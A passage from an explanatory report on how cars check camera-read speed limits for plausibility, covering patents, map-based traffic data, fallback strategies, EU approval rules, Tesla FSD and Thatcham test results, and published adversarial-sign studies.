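*Method and system for handling misclassification of speed signs* (Stenneth, 2020), a patent for the mapping company HERE, turns this into a calculation. The method is mainly meant to catch other numbers misread as speed limits. In the patent's example, a car traveling at 100 km/h passes a road sign marked "17b," and the camera system reads it as a 70 km/h limit.

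The calculation uses the speeds of the vehicles that observed the sign in the last 24 hours, and requires more than three observations. From these speeds it takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the speeds vary. It then works out how far the sign's value s is from the mean, in standard deviations:

z = |μ − s| / σ

It also calculates the standard error of the mean, σ / √n, where n is the number of vehicles. The smaller the standard error, the more precisely the data fix the average speed. Both results become weights between 0 and 1:

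closeness weight = 1 − e^(−1/z)

precision weight = 1 − e^(−50 / standard error)

The patent multiplies the two weights by a quality factor for the type of vehicle, currently the same for all vehicles. The product, w, gives the reliability factor:

reliability = 1 − (1 − 0.7w)^0.9

If the result is above a threshold, for example 0.3, the system accepts the sign. Otherwise it uses the map's limit. All the constants are adjustable starting values.

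Suppose that traffic averages 100 km/h with a standard deviation of 10, and take the precision weight and the quality factor as 1. The system would then treat four possible readings like this:

| Reading (km/h) | z | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.66 | accepts |
| 90 | 1 | 0.41 | accepts |
| 80 | 2 | 0.25 | rejects |
| 70 | 3 | 0.18 | rejects |

The cutoff falls at about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so here the system accepts any limit between about 84 and 116 km/h. Minnesota's method sets the limit at the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. If speeds follow a normal distribution, that speed is about one standard deviation above the mean, so the system accepts it. The range is too wide to catch a 100 misread as 90 or 110.

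The formula is more likely to accept a false limit when speeds vary a lot, because a high standard deviation makes z smaller. Yet Stenneth expects a high standard deviation when a camera has misclassified a sign. If the standard deviation were 20 km/h instead of 10, the false 70 would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the system would accept it with a reliability of 0.31. The precision weight is supposed to penalize such scattered data, but with four vehicles and a standard deviation of 20, the weight is still 0.99 at the suggested setting, so it makes almost no difference.

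The patent also allows the check to leave out observations made during rush hours, accidents, construction and other disruptions. It can leave out roads below the two highest classes in HERE's map, because speed bumps and stop signs make speeds on smaller roads too variable. Both exclusions are reasonable, but the second removes the residential streets where a false reading of 85 mph would be most dangerous. On a 35 mph street where drivers average 38 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph, that reading would be more than nine standard deviations above the mean, and the formula would easily reject it if the check ran there.

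### Zenuity's test of candidate limits

*Method and arrangement for validating speed limit information for a road vehicle* (Thelen, Amza and colleagues, 2023), a Zenuity patent with a priority date of March 2019, describes a system that checks one or more candidate limits against changes in how vehicles move instead of their average speed. The system receives signals about how one or more vehicles, including the car itself, changed their movement before and after the last place where it expected the limit to change. It uses these signals to evaluate its confidence in each candidate, validates or discards the candidates accordingly, and outputs the validated limit with the highest confidence.

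For example, suppose the map gives a limit of 50 km/h and the camera gives 80 as a car passes the edge of a village. If the vehicles ahead slow from 85 to 55 at that point, this supports the map's limit, but if they continue at 85, it supports the camera's.

Habitual speeding affects a test based on changes in speed less than one based on average speed. A driver who always goes 10 km/h over the limit still slows by about 30 km/h when the limit falls by 30 km/h. But drivers also slow for tight bends, speed cameras and tractors. When two candidate limits are close, such as 50 and 60 km/h, the speed changes may also be too similar to tell them apart.

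The system can also use the car's own movement, which helps when no other vehicle is in sight. While a person is driving, the car's speed reflects that person's judgment of the road. But if cruise control has already adopted a false limit, the resulting acceleration could seem to confirm that limit, so the system would have to ignore speed changes that the car made by itself.

### Traffic data in maps

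Map companies collect speeds from many vehicles and can do this checking before the data reach the car. *Unified Speed Restrictions* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a live feed of speed limits that the mapping company TomTom offers to carmakers. If the speeds of successive vehicles start to differ from the permanent limit, TomTom treats this as an indication of a temporary limit. It compares these speeds with road signs detected by vehicle cameras and, in some countries, with live data from road authorities. The speeds also help it find where one limit ends and the next begins.

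The article is TomTom's description of its own product and gives no error rate for this step. It does show that traffic speeds contribute to speed limit data on sale to carmakers, which the patents alone cannot establish. When traffic speeds disagree with a limit, HERE's patent treats this as evidence against a newly detected sign, while TomTom treats it as evidence against the stored limit. TomTom's interpretation is more likely to be right at new roadworks, and temporary limits are not rare, as TomTom estimates that they make up more than 10% of all speed limits.

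*Probe based variable speed sign value* (Fowe, Capota and Stenneth, 2021), another HERE patent, goes further and infers the number on a variable speed sign from the speeds of nearby vehicles. This would help because some cameras have trouble reading electronic signs. But authorities often lower variable limits because traffic is already slowing down, and then the speeds may reflect the congestion more than the sign.

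### A test on German yield signs

There is little published evidence on how well recorded speeds reveal errors in road data. Esselborn and colleagues tested this on yield signs rather than speed limits. They searched a map of Germany for signs that no longer existed, because such an entry could make an automated car brake unnecessarily.

The researchers used speed data from cars, recorded from May to August 2019. For each stretch of road leading to an intersection, they took its length, its speed limit and three points from the distribution of average speeds. They trained two autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and try to reconstruct it, one on roads with a yield sign in the map and the other on roads without one. If the map showed a yield sign on a road but the second network reconstructed that road's data better than the first, the sign was probably no longer there.

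The researchers checked the results against satellite images, mostly by looking at the lane markings. Of the signs the method flagged, 90% really were missing (precision), and it found an estimated 45% of all the missing signs (recall). The team estimated recall by labeling a random sample of 1,951 cases and extrapolating from it.

These results are useful for a map company because an employee can check each flagged sign, and any signs the method misses leave the map no worse than before. A car has to decide within seconds, with nobody to check its decision, so one wrong alarm in ten would matter more. The team also tried a rule-based statistical method, which is closer to a plausibility check, but it performed worse than the neural networks.

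The figures do not carry over to speed limits, which Esselborn and colleagues call the biggest open topic for further research. A yield sign affects speed briefly at one known point, while a speed limit applies along the whole road and changes more often. They also cite earlier work that inferred speed limits from GPS tracks and judge its accuracy too low for direct use in cars. Many of the false alarms came from intersections with a clear view and little traffic, where drivers did not need to slow down much despite the yield sign. Speed limits that drivers ignore would cause false alarms in the same way.

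### Congestion, speeding and empty roads

Congestion makes a wrong low limit look right. If traffic on a 70 mph motorway is crawling at 25 mph, a misread 30 fits the traffic speed better than the correct 70. The system in HERE's patent can switch the check off at rush hour, and Minnesota's engineers count only free-flowing vehicles for a similar reason. A car that checked limits against the traffic around it would need a comparable test for congestion, such as measuring the gaps between vehicles.

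It could also use traffic only as evidence that a reading is too low. Traffic can be slow for many reasons, but a steady stream of cars at 70 is hard to explain if the limit is 5. A rule that rejected readings far below the speed of surrounding traffic would have caught Colin Barnden's 5 mph reading on the motorway, and congestion could not trigger it. However, it would not catch a false 85, which is more dangerous in a car that accelerates by itself.

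Habitual speeding causes false rejections of low limits. Suppose a motorway has a temporary limit of 80 km/h at roadworks, but traffic still averages 105 km/h with a standard deviation of 12 km/h. The correct limit is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, so HERE's formula rejects it unless the system already has a record of the works. This error would occur at a place where people may be working beside the traffic. MnDOT has seen a milder form of the problem on two-lane rural highways, where measured speeds often suggest a higher limit than the department considers justified.

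Empty roads have no traffic data to compare a reading with. Esselborn and colleagues removed every stretch where 50 or fewer cars had sent data in four months, which cut their dataset by about a quarter. The method in HERE's patent needs only four observations, but they must fall within 24 hours, and a new sign has none when the first car passes it. A rule that rejected readings for lack of traffic data would reject nearly every sign on a quiet road, so the rule has to accept readings it can't check. If the car in McAfee's demonstration was on a test track, as Mind Matters reports, the altered sign would have been accepted for this reason.

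## What the car does when a reading fails a check

After a car rejects a reading, it still needs a limit to display, to use in speeding warnings or to set as a target speed. The fallback value matters most after a false rejection, because the car has discarded a correct reading.

### Five fallbacks

The car can keep the old limit, use the map's value, apply the default limit, show no limit, or ask the driver. The table compares the results in three situations, using Alabama's default limits of 30 mph in urban areas and 65 mph on four-lane roads. The comparison assumes that the car has correctly identified the road it is on and that its map is accurate except that it omits the roadworks.

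| Fallback | False 85 on a 35 mph street | Real 45 at roadworks on a 65 mph four-lane road | Real 65 after turning from a 35 mph street onto a four-lane road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old limit | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Map value | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Default limit | 30 | 65 | 65 |
| No limit | none | none | none |
| Ask the driver | 35 if the driver declines | 45 if the driver accepts | 65 if the driver accepts |

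All five work reasonably well against the false 85. At the roadworks, however, the first three give 65, because the temporary limit is not in the car's memory, the map or the law. The driver sees a limit 20 mph too high while passing workers.

Keeping the old limit requires no extra data, but if the check rejects a correct reading, the error lasts until the car accepts another sign or the old limit expires. The error can outlast the trip because the European Commission requires speed assistance systems to retain the limit when the driver switches the car off and on again, unless the system can work it out from another source, such as a map, when the car sets off.

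The map's value is usually better after a turn, since it belongs to the new road. But if an authority has changed a limit since the map was made, a car that rejects the new sign goes back to the old limit. Some maps have no limits for individual streets. The Commission accepts that a map might contain only the coordinates of urban and non-urban areas and the main expressways and motorways. In a car with such a map, falling back on the map amounts to using the default limit.

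The default limit is wrong wherever a sign sets a different one. On the 35 mph street, the default of 30 is only 5 mph too low, but outside a school with a real 20 sign, it would be 10 mph too high.

Showing no limit avoids giving the driver a wrong number, but it also turns off the speeding warning, which the EU rules require only when the system has a limit to compare with the car's speed. When signs are hidden, missing or ambiguous and the system cannot determine the limit, the rules require the car to show a dedicated signal. If the car also displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. The rules do not list an undamaged, clearly visible sign with an implausible number among these circumstances, but the question mark would suit a rejected reading too. The car could then display an assumed limit without presenting it as one read from a sign.

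The car can ask the driver, who may have seen the sign. But if the prompt appears two seconds after the car passes the sign, the car has traveled another 31 m at 35 mph, or 63 m at 70 mph. The driver then has to answer from memory, and a driver who was watching the traffic may not have noticed the sign.

### How much a wrong number can do

The right fallback also depends on how much control the reading has over the car's speed. If the car only displays the reading, an error does little harm as long as the driver knows the real limit, but a driver who doesn't know it may believe the wrong number.

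A warning based on a false reading annoys the driver. Under the EU rules, a car with an acoustic warning must sound it after three seconds if the car is traveling at 130% of the limit or more, and the sound may last no longer than five seconds. A false 5 mph reading on a motorway would therefore cause a short sound and a flashing symbol. If this happens often, the driver may switch the system off, as the rules allow, and lose its correct warnings until the next start.

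A false low limit can do more harm when the system holds the car's speed down. The EU rules allow such a system to slow the car by up to 3 m/s², enough to lose 60 mph in about nine seconds. The driver can override the EU design without flooring the accelerator, so Colin Barnden's fear that a car enforcing the false 5 would have "no way to accelerate to the speed limit" does not apply to it. But the control can resume if the driver fully releases the pedal for more than six seconds, so the driver might have to override it repeatedly on a long motorway trip.

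Automatic acceleration is the most dangerous case. Koopman told The Ojo-Yoshida Report that the BMW X5 incident amounted to "phantom acceleration," by analogy with phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no good reason.

A car can use one fallback for the display and another for the cruise control. This illustrative version treats implausible increases and decreases differently:

```
INPUTS
    reading      speed value that has failed a check, in mph
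    limit        limit in force before the reading
    set_speed    speed the cruise control is aiming for

keep set_speed unless the driver changes it

IF reading > limit
    show the old limit with a question mark
ELSE
    show no limit, and ask the driver to choose a speed
```

After a false reading of 85 on a 35 mph street, the car stays at 35. After a false 5 on a motorway, it stays at 70 and the driver gets an unnecessary question. If a real 70 fails the check as the car joins an interstate, the car stays too slow until the driver acts, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. The real 45 at the roadworks is the weak point, because the car continues at 65 until the driver responds, although the display no longer shows 65 as the correct limit.

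### Confirmation and gradual acceleration

Koopman proposed two ways to involve the driver. The car could ask the driver to confirm a speed change before making it. It could also accelerate gradually, or not at all, once it reaches the speed limit, unless the driver confirms the change. Koopman reasoned that this "gives drivers time to react and override."

Accelerating gradually could limit how much speed a car gains before the driver reacts to a false limit. Suppose a car at 30 mph adopts a false limit of 110 mph, and the driver takes five seconds to notice and brake. At 2 m/s², a brisk but ordinary rate, the car reaches 52 mph in that time. At 0.5 m/s², it reaches only 36 mph, although the driver may take longer to notice the slower increase.

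The gentle rate is a disadvantage when the new limit is real. A car that joins a motorway at 35 mph would need 31 seconds to reach 70 at the gentle rate, compared with 8 seconds at the brisk one, so the driver would have to use the accelerator to merge safely. A carmaker could use the gentle rate only for readings that fail a check, which would leave most trips unaffected.

Confirmation has a different weakness in that drivers may accept limits out of habit. The prototype by Moutarde and colleagues validated 125 correct limits for every wrong one, so a driver asked to confirm each would almost always have been right to accept. The 2016 Tesla's double tap made it easy to accept a limit out of habit, although McAfee did not measure how often ordinary drivers would accept a false 85.

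A plausibility check can make drivers less likely to accept prompts out of habit, because the car asks them to confirm only suspicious readings. The prompts are then rarer, and a larger share of them concern real errors. This works only if the check rejects few correct readings. If a jump rule triggered a prompt at every lawful change from 30 to 55 mph at the edge of a town, the driver would soon accept those prompts out of habit too.

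Lack of time for the driver to respond, which also worried Koopman, is a stronger objection to letting the car act first than to having it ask first. If the car keeps its speed until the driver answers, a slow answer to a proposed increase does no harm. A slow answer to a proposed decrease can be dangerous, so it makes more sense for the car to slow down first and let the driver override, provided the lower limit is plausible.

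At a panel in January 2023, MIT research scientist Bryan Reimer said that people decide more slowly than an AI system but respond much better to "gray information." An implausible sign is one example, since a driver can usually tell at once that a village street does not have a limit of 110.

A confirmation button could also let a carmaker shift blame to the driver, if the carmaker treated each tap as proof that the driver had checked the limit. Junko Yoshida, the editor of The Ojo-Yoshida Report, criticized carmakers for using the human driver as a "component" of their safeguards and thought their aim was to avoid liability. Koopman's proposals are more defensible as additions to automatic checks than as replacements. A car in Britain, for example, can reject a reading of 110 mph without asking the driver.

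### Taking the lowest of several sources

Koopman suggested that the BMW could have taken the minimum of several sources. This method doesn't need an answer from the driver. The next table compares the minimum with the median (the middle value) of three sources: the camera, the map and the limit the car stored on its last trip on the road. All speeds are in mph.

| Situation | Camera | Map | Last trip | Minimum | Median | Correct limit |
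|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign on an American street | 85 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| False reading on a British motorway | 5 | 70 | 70 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Roadworks on a British motorway | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Street where the limit has risen from 30 to 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Taking the minimum rejects the 85 and accepts the real roadworks sign, but it also accepts the false 5. Taking the median rejects both the 5 and the roadworks sign, because in each case the camera gives a lower number than the other two sources. Neither method adopts the new 40 limit until the map or the remembered value changes.

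A list of valid limits can distinguish the two motorway cases. British authorities post limits of 50 but not 5, so a car that removed impossible values before taking the minimum would get the correct limits, 70 and 50. The check would still miss the Volkswagen Golf's false 30, because 30 is a valid limit.

If the minimum included the limit in force just before the sign, the result could never be higher than that limit. A car that left a 30 mph village could never return to a higher limit, and each lower sign would reduce its limit permanently. The limit remembered from an earlier trip does not have this effect, because it belongs to the road the car is on now. However, the car has to store the limit it finally established on that trip, not the raw reading. Otherwise, a camera that made the same mistake every time would supply two of the three numbers.

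Using the lowest plausible speed limit is therefore a reasonable safeguard against unwanted acceleration, but a poor way to determine the actual limit. A cruise control could avoid accelerating past that value without also braking down to it.

### May a European car discard a sign?

According to recital 4 of the EU regulation on speed assistance, the presence of real signs with a number "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information," which seems at first to forbid rejecting signs. However, recital 6 states that systems may face signs that are missing, vandalized, manipulated, damaged or in the wrong place. It concludes that the driver is always responsible for obeying the traffic rules and that speed assistance is a "best-effort" system, but not that the system should ignore such signs.

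Recitals help interpret an EU law but do not impose obligations. The binding requirements for carmakers are in the regulation's articles and annexes. Annex I is more flexible than recital 4, as Annex I requires the system to recognize every sign that shows a number applicable to the vehicle, at least when the sign has the standard design and position, is not covered, and is not significantly damaged, including by vandalism.

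The duty to recognize the number does not clearly apply to an altered sign, and a car may discard the reading. Annex I also requires a design that avoids or minimizes errors in real driving, which supports plausibility checks. Rejecting a misreading of an intact sign does not make the car less compliant, because it had already failed to recognize the sign correctly.

The legal risk comes from rejecting a correct reading of an intact sign, so a carmaker has to choose rules that rarely do this. This is an interpretation of the regulation, which does not mention plausibility checks by name. The regulation does allow the system to anticipate a change of limit from the movements of other vehicles, merging lanes and intersections. A carmaker may therefore use information about the surroundings, although anticipating a limit is different from overruling a sign.

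The approval tests penalize false rejections more than missed errors. The test with unmapped signs includes at least three, and the car must display the right value for each, so it fails if it rejects a single correct reading.

The road test is less strict, with a 10% allowance for wrong limits. It also gives carmakers less reason to guard against fake signs, because the testing organization may not count an error caused by a very realistic sign that does not apply to the road. A rule that caught such a sign would make the car safer but might not improve its score.

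### The Belgian test of Tesla's FSD

A test in Belgium shows what can happen when a car uses another source instead of a correct reading. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. The car was running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which performs most driving tasks while the driver watches the road.

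The car's screen showed that it had recognized 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* adds that in some cases the 30 appeared briefly before the display went back to 50. The word "misreads" in the Claims Journal headline is misleading for the recognized signs, because the camera system had read them correctly. The car showed too high a limit on roughly 90% of the segments tested.

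FSD exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 segments with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region and in 5 of 12 residential zones with a 20 km/h limit. The group had set the speed offset, which lets FSD drive above the limit by a chosen percentage, to zero, so the offset cannot explain the results.

Johanna.be's own summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), gives an average speed of 44 km/h on the segments where FSD was speeding. Carscoops explains that this is the average of the highest speeds on each segment, not a cruising speed. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. That comparison applies only to the fastest moments of the drive, but a collision could happen at any of those moments.

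The cause of the wrong display is not public. The car might have given priority to an outdated map value, applied a default limit, or treated the 30 as valid for only a short distance. The 50 could be a default, because the EU's sign catalog lists 50 km/h as the usual limit in Belgian urban areas, with a note allowing 30 instead if the system can determine the region. But 50 is also a common limit on maps, and nothing published shows that a plausibility check rejected the 30.

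Whatever the cause, the effect on the driver was the same as that of a false rejection with a bad fallback. The sign was real, the camera system had recognized it, and the display gave a higher number. The principle in recital 4 would have produced the right answer here, as would taking the minimum of 30 and 50. (It is less certain that the speed assistance rules governed the display during the test, because they allow a carmaker to deactivate the assistance while certain automated systems control the speed.)

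The wrong display does not fully explain the speeding. If the 90% figure applies to the 29 Brussels segments, the car showed too high a limit on about 26 of them but broke the real limit on only 16. Traffic or the street layout may have kept it slower on the others. Johanna.be claims only that the behavior can mislead drivers and contribute to the system's own speeding.

As Carscoops points out, the test covered one car, one software version and a selection of Belgian roads, so it cannot establish how often other Teslas make this error. Its percentages also cannot be compared with those from the EU road test, which requires a mix of urban roads, rural roads and motorways. But the error was frequent on those streets, occurring on about nine segments in ten.

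Johanna.be sent its report on 7 September 2026 to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that had approved FSD in April, and to the Flemish transport ministry, which had authorized it in Belgium. The group asked both to reconsider. RDW told Reuters that it would consider the report in its monitoring and that conclusions required a thorough evaluation. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100% responsible."

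Neither response explains the 50 on the display. The appeal to the driver's responsibility is especially weak here, since a driver who has missed the sign may rely on the display, which shows the wrong limit. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. According to Claims Journal, Tesla had published a study earlier that month which found that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. Matching the traffic does not excuse speeding in a 30 zone if the other drivers are also speeding.

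RDW has since approved a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10%, but this does not address the problem. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla requested the reduction and that RDW announced its approval on 3 November. If a car wrongly uses a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, the 10% offset still allows it to drive at 55 km/h, compared with 75 km/h before the change.

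Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve it across the bloc, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

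## Which misreadings the rules catch and which they miss

### A misread first digit

To compare the rules on the same error, suppose a camera reads a 35 mph sign on a street where the limit is already 35, and the classifier gets the first digit wrong. Excluding 95, which no American authority posts, the reading can be 15, 25, 45, 55, 65, 75 or 85. On a 65 mph highway, the same kind of error gives 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 75 or 85. The table lists the wrong readings that each rule rejects. The assumed road-class caps are 45 mph for the street and 70 mph for the highway.

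| Rule | Rejects on the 35 mph street | Rejects on the 65 mph highway |
|---|---|---|
| National maximum of 85 mph | none | none |
| State maximum of 70 mph | 75, 85 | 75, 85 |
| Jump limit of 20 mph | 65, 75, 85 | 15, 25, 35 |
| Road-class cap | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 75, 85 |

On the street, the national maximum catches none of the seven errors, the state maximum two, the jump limit three and the road-class cap four. The cap catches every error that the other rules catch, so combining them adds nothing. The readings 15, 25 and 45 pass every rule, and McAfee's laboratory classifiers misread a 35 sign as 45.

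On the highway, the caps reject readings that are too high, and the jump limit rejects readings that are much too low. Together they catch five of the seven misreadings, missing only 45 and 55.

The jump limit's results also depend on the previous road's speed limit. If the car enters the 35 mph street from a 55 mph road, the jump limit rejects 15, 25 and 85. Together with the cap, it catches six of the seven errors and misses only the 45. But if the previous speed limit was 60 mph, the jump limit also rejects the correct reading of 35, because it is a drop of 25 mph.

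A misread second digit is much easier to catch. Of the nine wrong digits that could replace the 5 in 35, eight give a number that is not a multiple of 5, and only 30 would pass the step test. A classifier with fixed sign types would never output those eight numbers, so its only possible second-digit error on this sign is 30, which the rules miss.

These counts treat every wrong digit as equally likely. The rules catch more than four in seven misreadings on the street if most errors turn a 3 into an 8, and fewer if most errors are like those in McAfee's laboratory.

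### Rare errors and frequent rejections

A rule that catches many errors can still be wrong most of the times it rejects something, because wrong readings are rare and correct ones are common. The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Suppose that 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong, and that a set of rules catches 40% of the wrong readings but also rejects 0.5% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 readings:

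- 100 are wrong, and the rules catch 40 of them and miss 60;
- 99,900 are correct, and the rules reject about 500 of them.

Of roughly 540 rejections, only 40 are real errors, or about 7%. The general formula is:

share of rejections that are real errors = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

p is the share of readings that are wrong, c is the share of wrong readings that the rules catch, and f is the share of correct readings that they reject. In the next table, c stays at 40% while p and f vary.

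| Wrong readings (p) | Correct readings rejected (f) | Rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% |

An error rate of 1% is plausible. Moutarde and colleagues reported that their 2009 prototype misclassified about that share of signs, although a modern camera should do better. As cameras improve, a larger share of the rules' rejections will be false, unless the carmaker also makes the rules more cautious about rejecting readings.

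The list of valid national limits, in the last row of the table, never rejects a correct reading as long as it is up to date and the car identifies the country correctly. Only the jump and context rules push f above zero. A carmaker could therefore have the car silently discard readings that fail the list but respond more mildly to those that fail only a jump rule, for example by asking the driver.

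The rules can be useful even at 7%. In the example, they reject about 12 correct readings for each error they catch, which is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 12 times as harmful as a false rejection. That may well be the case when a car that accelerates by itself reads a false 85 on a residential street, but probably not when the car only displays the limit and the driver can ignore it.

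The calculation also spreads false rejections evenly over all signs, but in practice they would recur at the same places. If a rule rejects a new sign because it conflicts with an old map, it will do so on every trip until someone updates the map. Kamin, a Cybertruck owner in Tennessee, describes something like this on an owners' forum. After new 45 mph signs went up on a local road, Kamin says, the truck detected them but ignored them because it gave more weight to outdated map data. This explanation is Kamin's inference. If it is right, a driver who uses that road daily gets a wrong limit every day, however low the average rate of false rejections is.

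### Thatcham's results by distance and by change of limit

Real error rates are higher than 1 in 1,000 when the test includes every cause of a wrong displayed limit. For its three cars, Thatcham Research measured the share of the distance over which the display was right, as the EU approval test does, and the share of limit changes after which it was right.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
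|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG would pass the EU's 90% threshold for total distance, yet it showed the wrong limit after about one in four speed limit changes. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, as Autocar notes, so slow displays do not explain the gap. Thatcham also told Autocar that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

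The two scores differ because a long stretch of motorway with one correct limit counts for many miles but only one change. For the MG, 25.7% of changes were wrong but only 8.7% of the distance. If each error began at a change and ended by the next one, the MG's wrong stretches were on average about a third as long as a typical stretch between changes, and the BMW's about a sixth. Most errors were therefore fairly short, unlike Colin Barnden's 30 miles at 5 mph.

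Neither score includes a count of impossible values, so it is unclear how many errors a plausibility check could have caught. Autocar describes the BMW's errors as limit changes that the system either misidentified or missed. When a system misses a sign, the old limit stays on the display and there is no new reading to check. Some of the apparent misses could also be correct readings that a rule rejected, since a jump rule is most likely to reject a correct reading when the limit changes.

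The Tesla's reading was usually wrong by 10 mph in either direction, which allows a rough estimate of how many of its errors a list of valid limits would catch. Britain has six ordinary limits, from 20 to 70 mph, so twelve errors of 10 mph are possible. Only two of them, a 20 shown as 10 and a 70 shown as 80, would fail the list. If the Tesla's errors were spread evenly across the range, the list would have caught perhaps one in six of them, and fewer if they were concentrated on the middle values.

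Some of the Tesla's errors came from its map data rather than its camera. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham told Auto Express that the car struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse, and that LED signs were also a problem. A rule that tests only camera readings cannot catch a wrong limit from the map. The car would have to apply the rule to the final value, whatever its source. This is close to the check on commanded speed that Missy Cummings proposed.

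A car with a map does not necessarily use it to check the camera's readings, and the MG may be an example. Euro NCAP, the European organization that rates car safety, notes that the ZS Hybrid combines limits from a map with live camera readings. If Thatcham drove that version, the car displayed impossible limits despite having a second source. The system may have used the camera's reading whenever the two sources disagreed, as McLachlan and colleagues believed their BMW did.

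Al-Ani recommends the simplest of the rules in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). He says carmakers should align their systems with the limits defined for each market and filter out readings that fall outside them. This would do little for the MG's overall score if most of its errors were missed signs or misreadings that were still valid limits.

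### Wrong readings with ordinary values

*Tesla Cybertruck Owner Reports That His Truck Incorrectly Read the 25 MPH* (Aregay, 21 July 2026) describes a truck that read a 25 mph sign in a residential neighborhood as 55, an ordinary speed limit, and began to accelerate quickly. This is one owner's account, but it is recent and concerns a much newer Tesla than the 2016 cars in McAfee's test.

A reading of 55 mph passes a check against the national maximum or any state maximum, since the lowest one listed in 2020, in Washington, DC, was 55. The 45 mph cap in the count above would reject it, as would a 20 mph limit on jumps from the previous speed limit. The case is a good argument for rules based on the road class or the previous limit. If the account is accurate, the truck either had no such rule or had one that did not work there, for instance because the map gave the wrong road class or the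 threshold was more than 30 mph. The jump from 25 to 55 is only 5 mph larger than the lawful change from 30 to 55 at the edge of a small town, so a carmaker trying to avoid false rejections might well choose a threshold that allows it.

An ordinary value can also come from a sign that has nothing to do with speed. NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), an owner's complaint to the American road safety regulator, describes an Illinois road sign marked 83 and 60. The owner says the car, which was on Autopilot, took 60 as the speed limit and changed its speed to 60 mph. Both were probably highway numbers. The step test would have rejected 83, which is not a multiple of 5, but it accepts 60. A jump rule would have caught the error only if the real limit was well below or above 60.

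*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a test that deliberately caused the same kind of error, using printed lottery advertisements with slightly modified numbers on a car in front. A Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display for existing cars, misread one advertisement as a 30 km/h sign and another as a 50 km/h sign. Both are among the most common limits in European towns, so no rule based on valid numbers or legal maxima would reject them. In a town, most jump and context rules would accept them too. On a motorway, a jump rule could reject the 30, but it might also reject a real limit at roadworks.

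In all three cases the camera system produced a number that an authority might have posted nearby. An attacker who knows the rules can choose such a number deliberately. In a car with a 45 mph cap, for example, the attacker would have no reason to aim for 85 when 45 would pass. Plausibility checks therefore limit how large an error an attacker can cause more than how often the attacker succeeds.

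### Hidden signs on four production cars

Most research on attacks against sign recognition tests classifiers in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how cars on sale would respond. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but each is a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 or Hyundai Tucson.

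The team drove the cars at 5 mph on the empty roof of a parking structure, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. It reproduced three published methods for designing stickers that hide a sign from a detector, and used each method with two publicly available detectors. Counting only the signs that each car supported, this gave 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, and the team ran each one three times.

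Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. None of the 18 combinations with the speed limit sign succeeded on any of the three cars that could read it. The original papers reported an average success rate of about 52% against detectors other than those the stickers were designed for.

One of the three methods came from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which reported that it could hide a sign from a new 2021 car and also make the system mistake the sign for another. Wang and colleagues could not hide either sign from any of their four cars with this method. The results do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues tested different vehicles and had to rebuild the method from the paper, since its code was not public. But the results suggest that success on one car is poor evidence about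 others.

This is reassuring about speed limit signs, but it is not evidence for or against plausibility checks, because a rule has nothing to test when the sign is hidden. The study left attacks that change one sign into another, like McAfee's tape, to later work.

In the control runs, all three cars displayed the limit from the plain 25 mph sign every time, although the sign stood on a roof where no map could have recorded it. This means none of them rejects a sign merely because the map does not confirm it, at least where the map lists no limit. Wang and colleagues also searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that sell sign recognition in the United States. For 12 of them, they found no mention of any source besides the camera, though this is weak evidence that the cars use no other source.

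### How memory affects hidden and false signs

The low success rate led Wang and colleagues to examine how cars store detected signs. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and then covered it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove past the sign, three of the four cars still responded as if it were visible. The cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only when about halfway past the sign's position. The researchers call this spatial memorization, because the car keeps the detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes.

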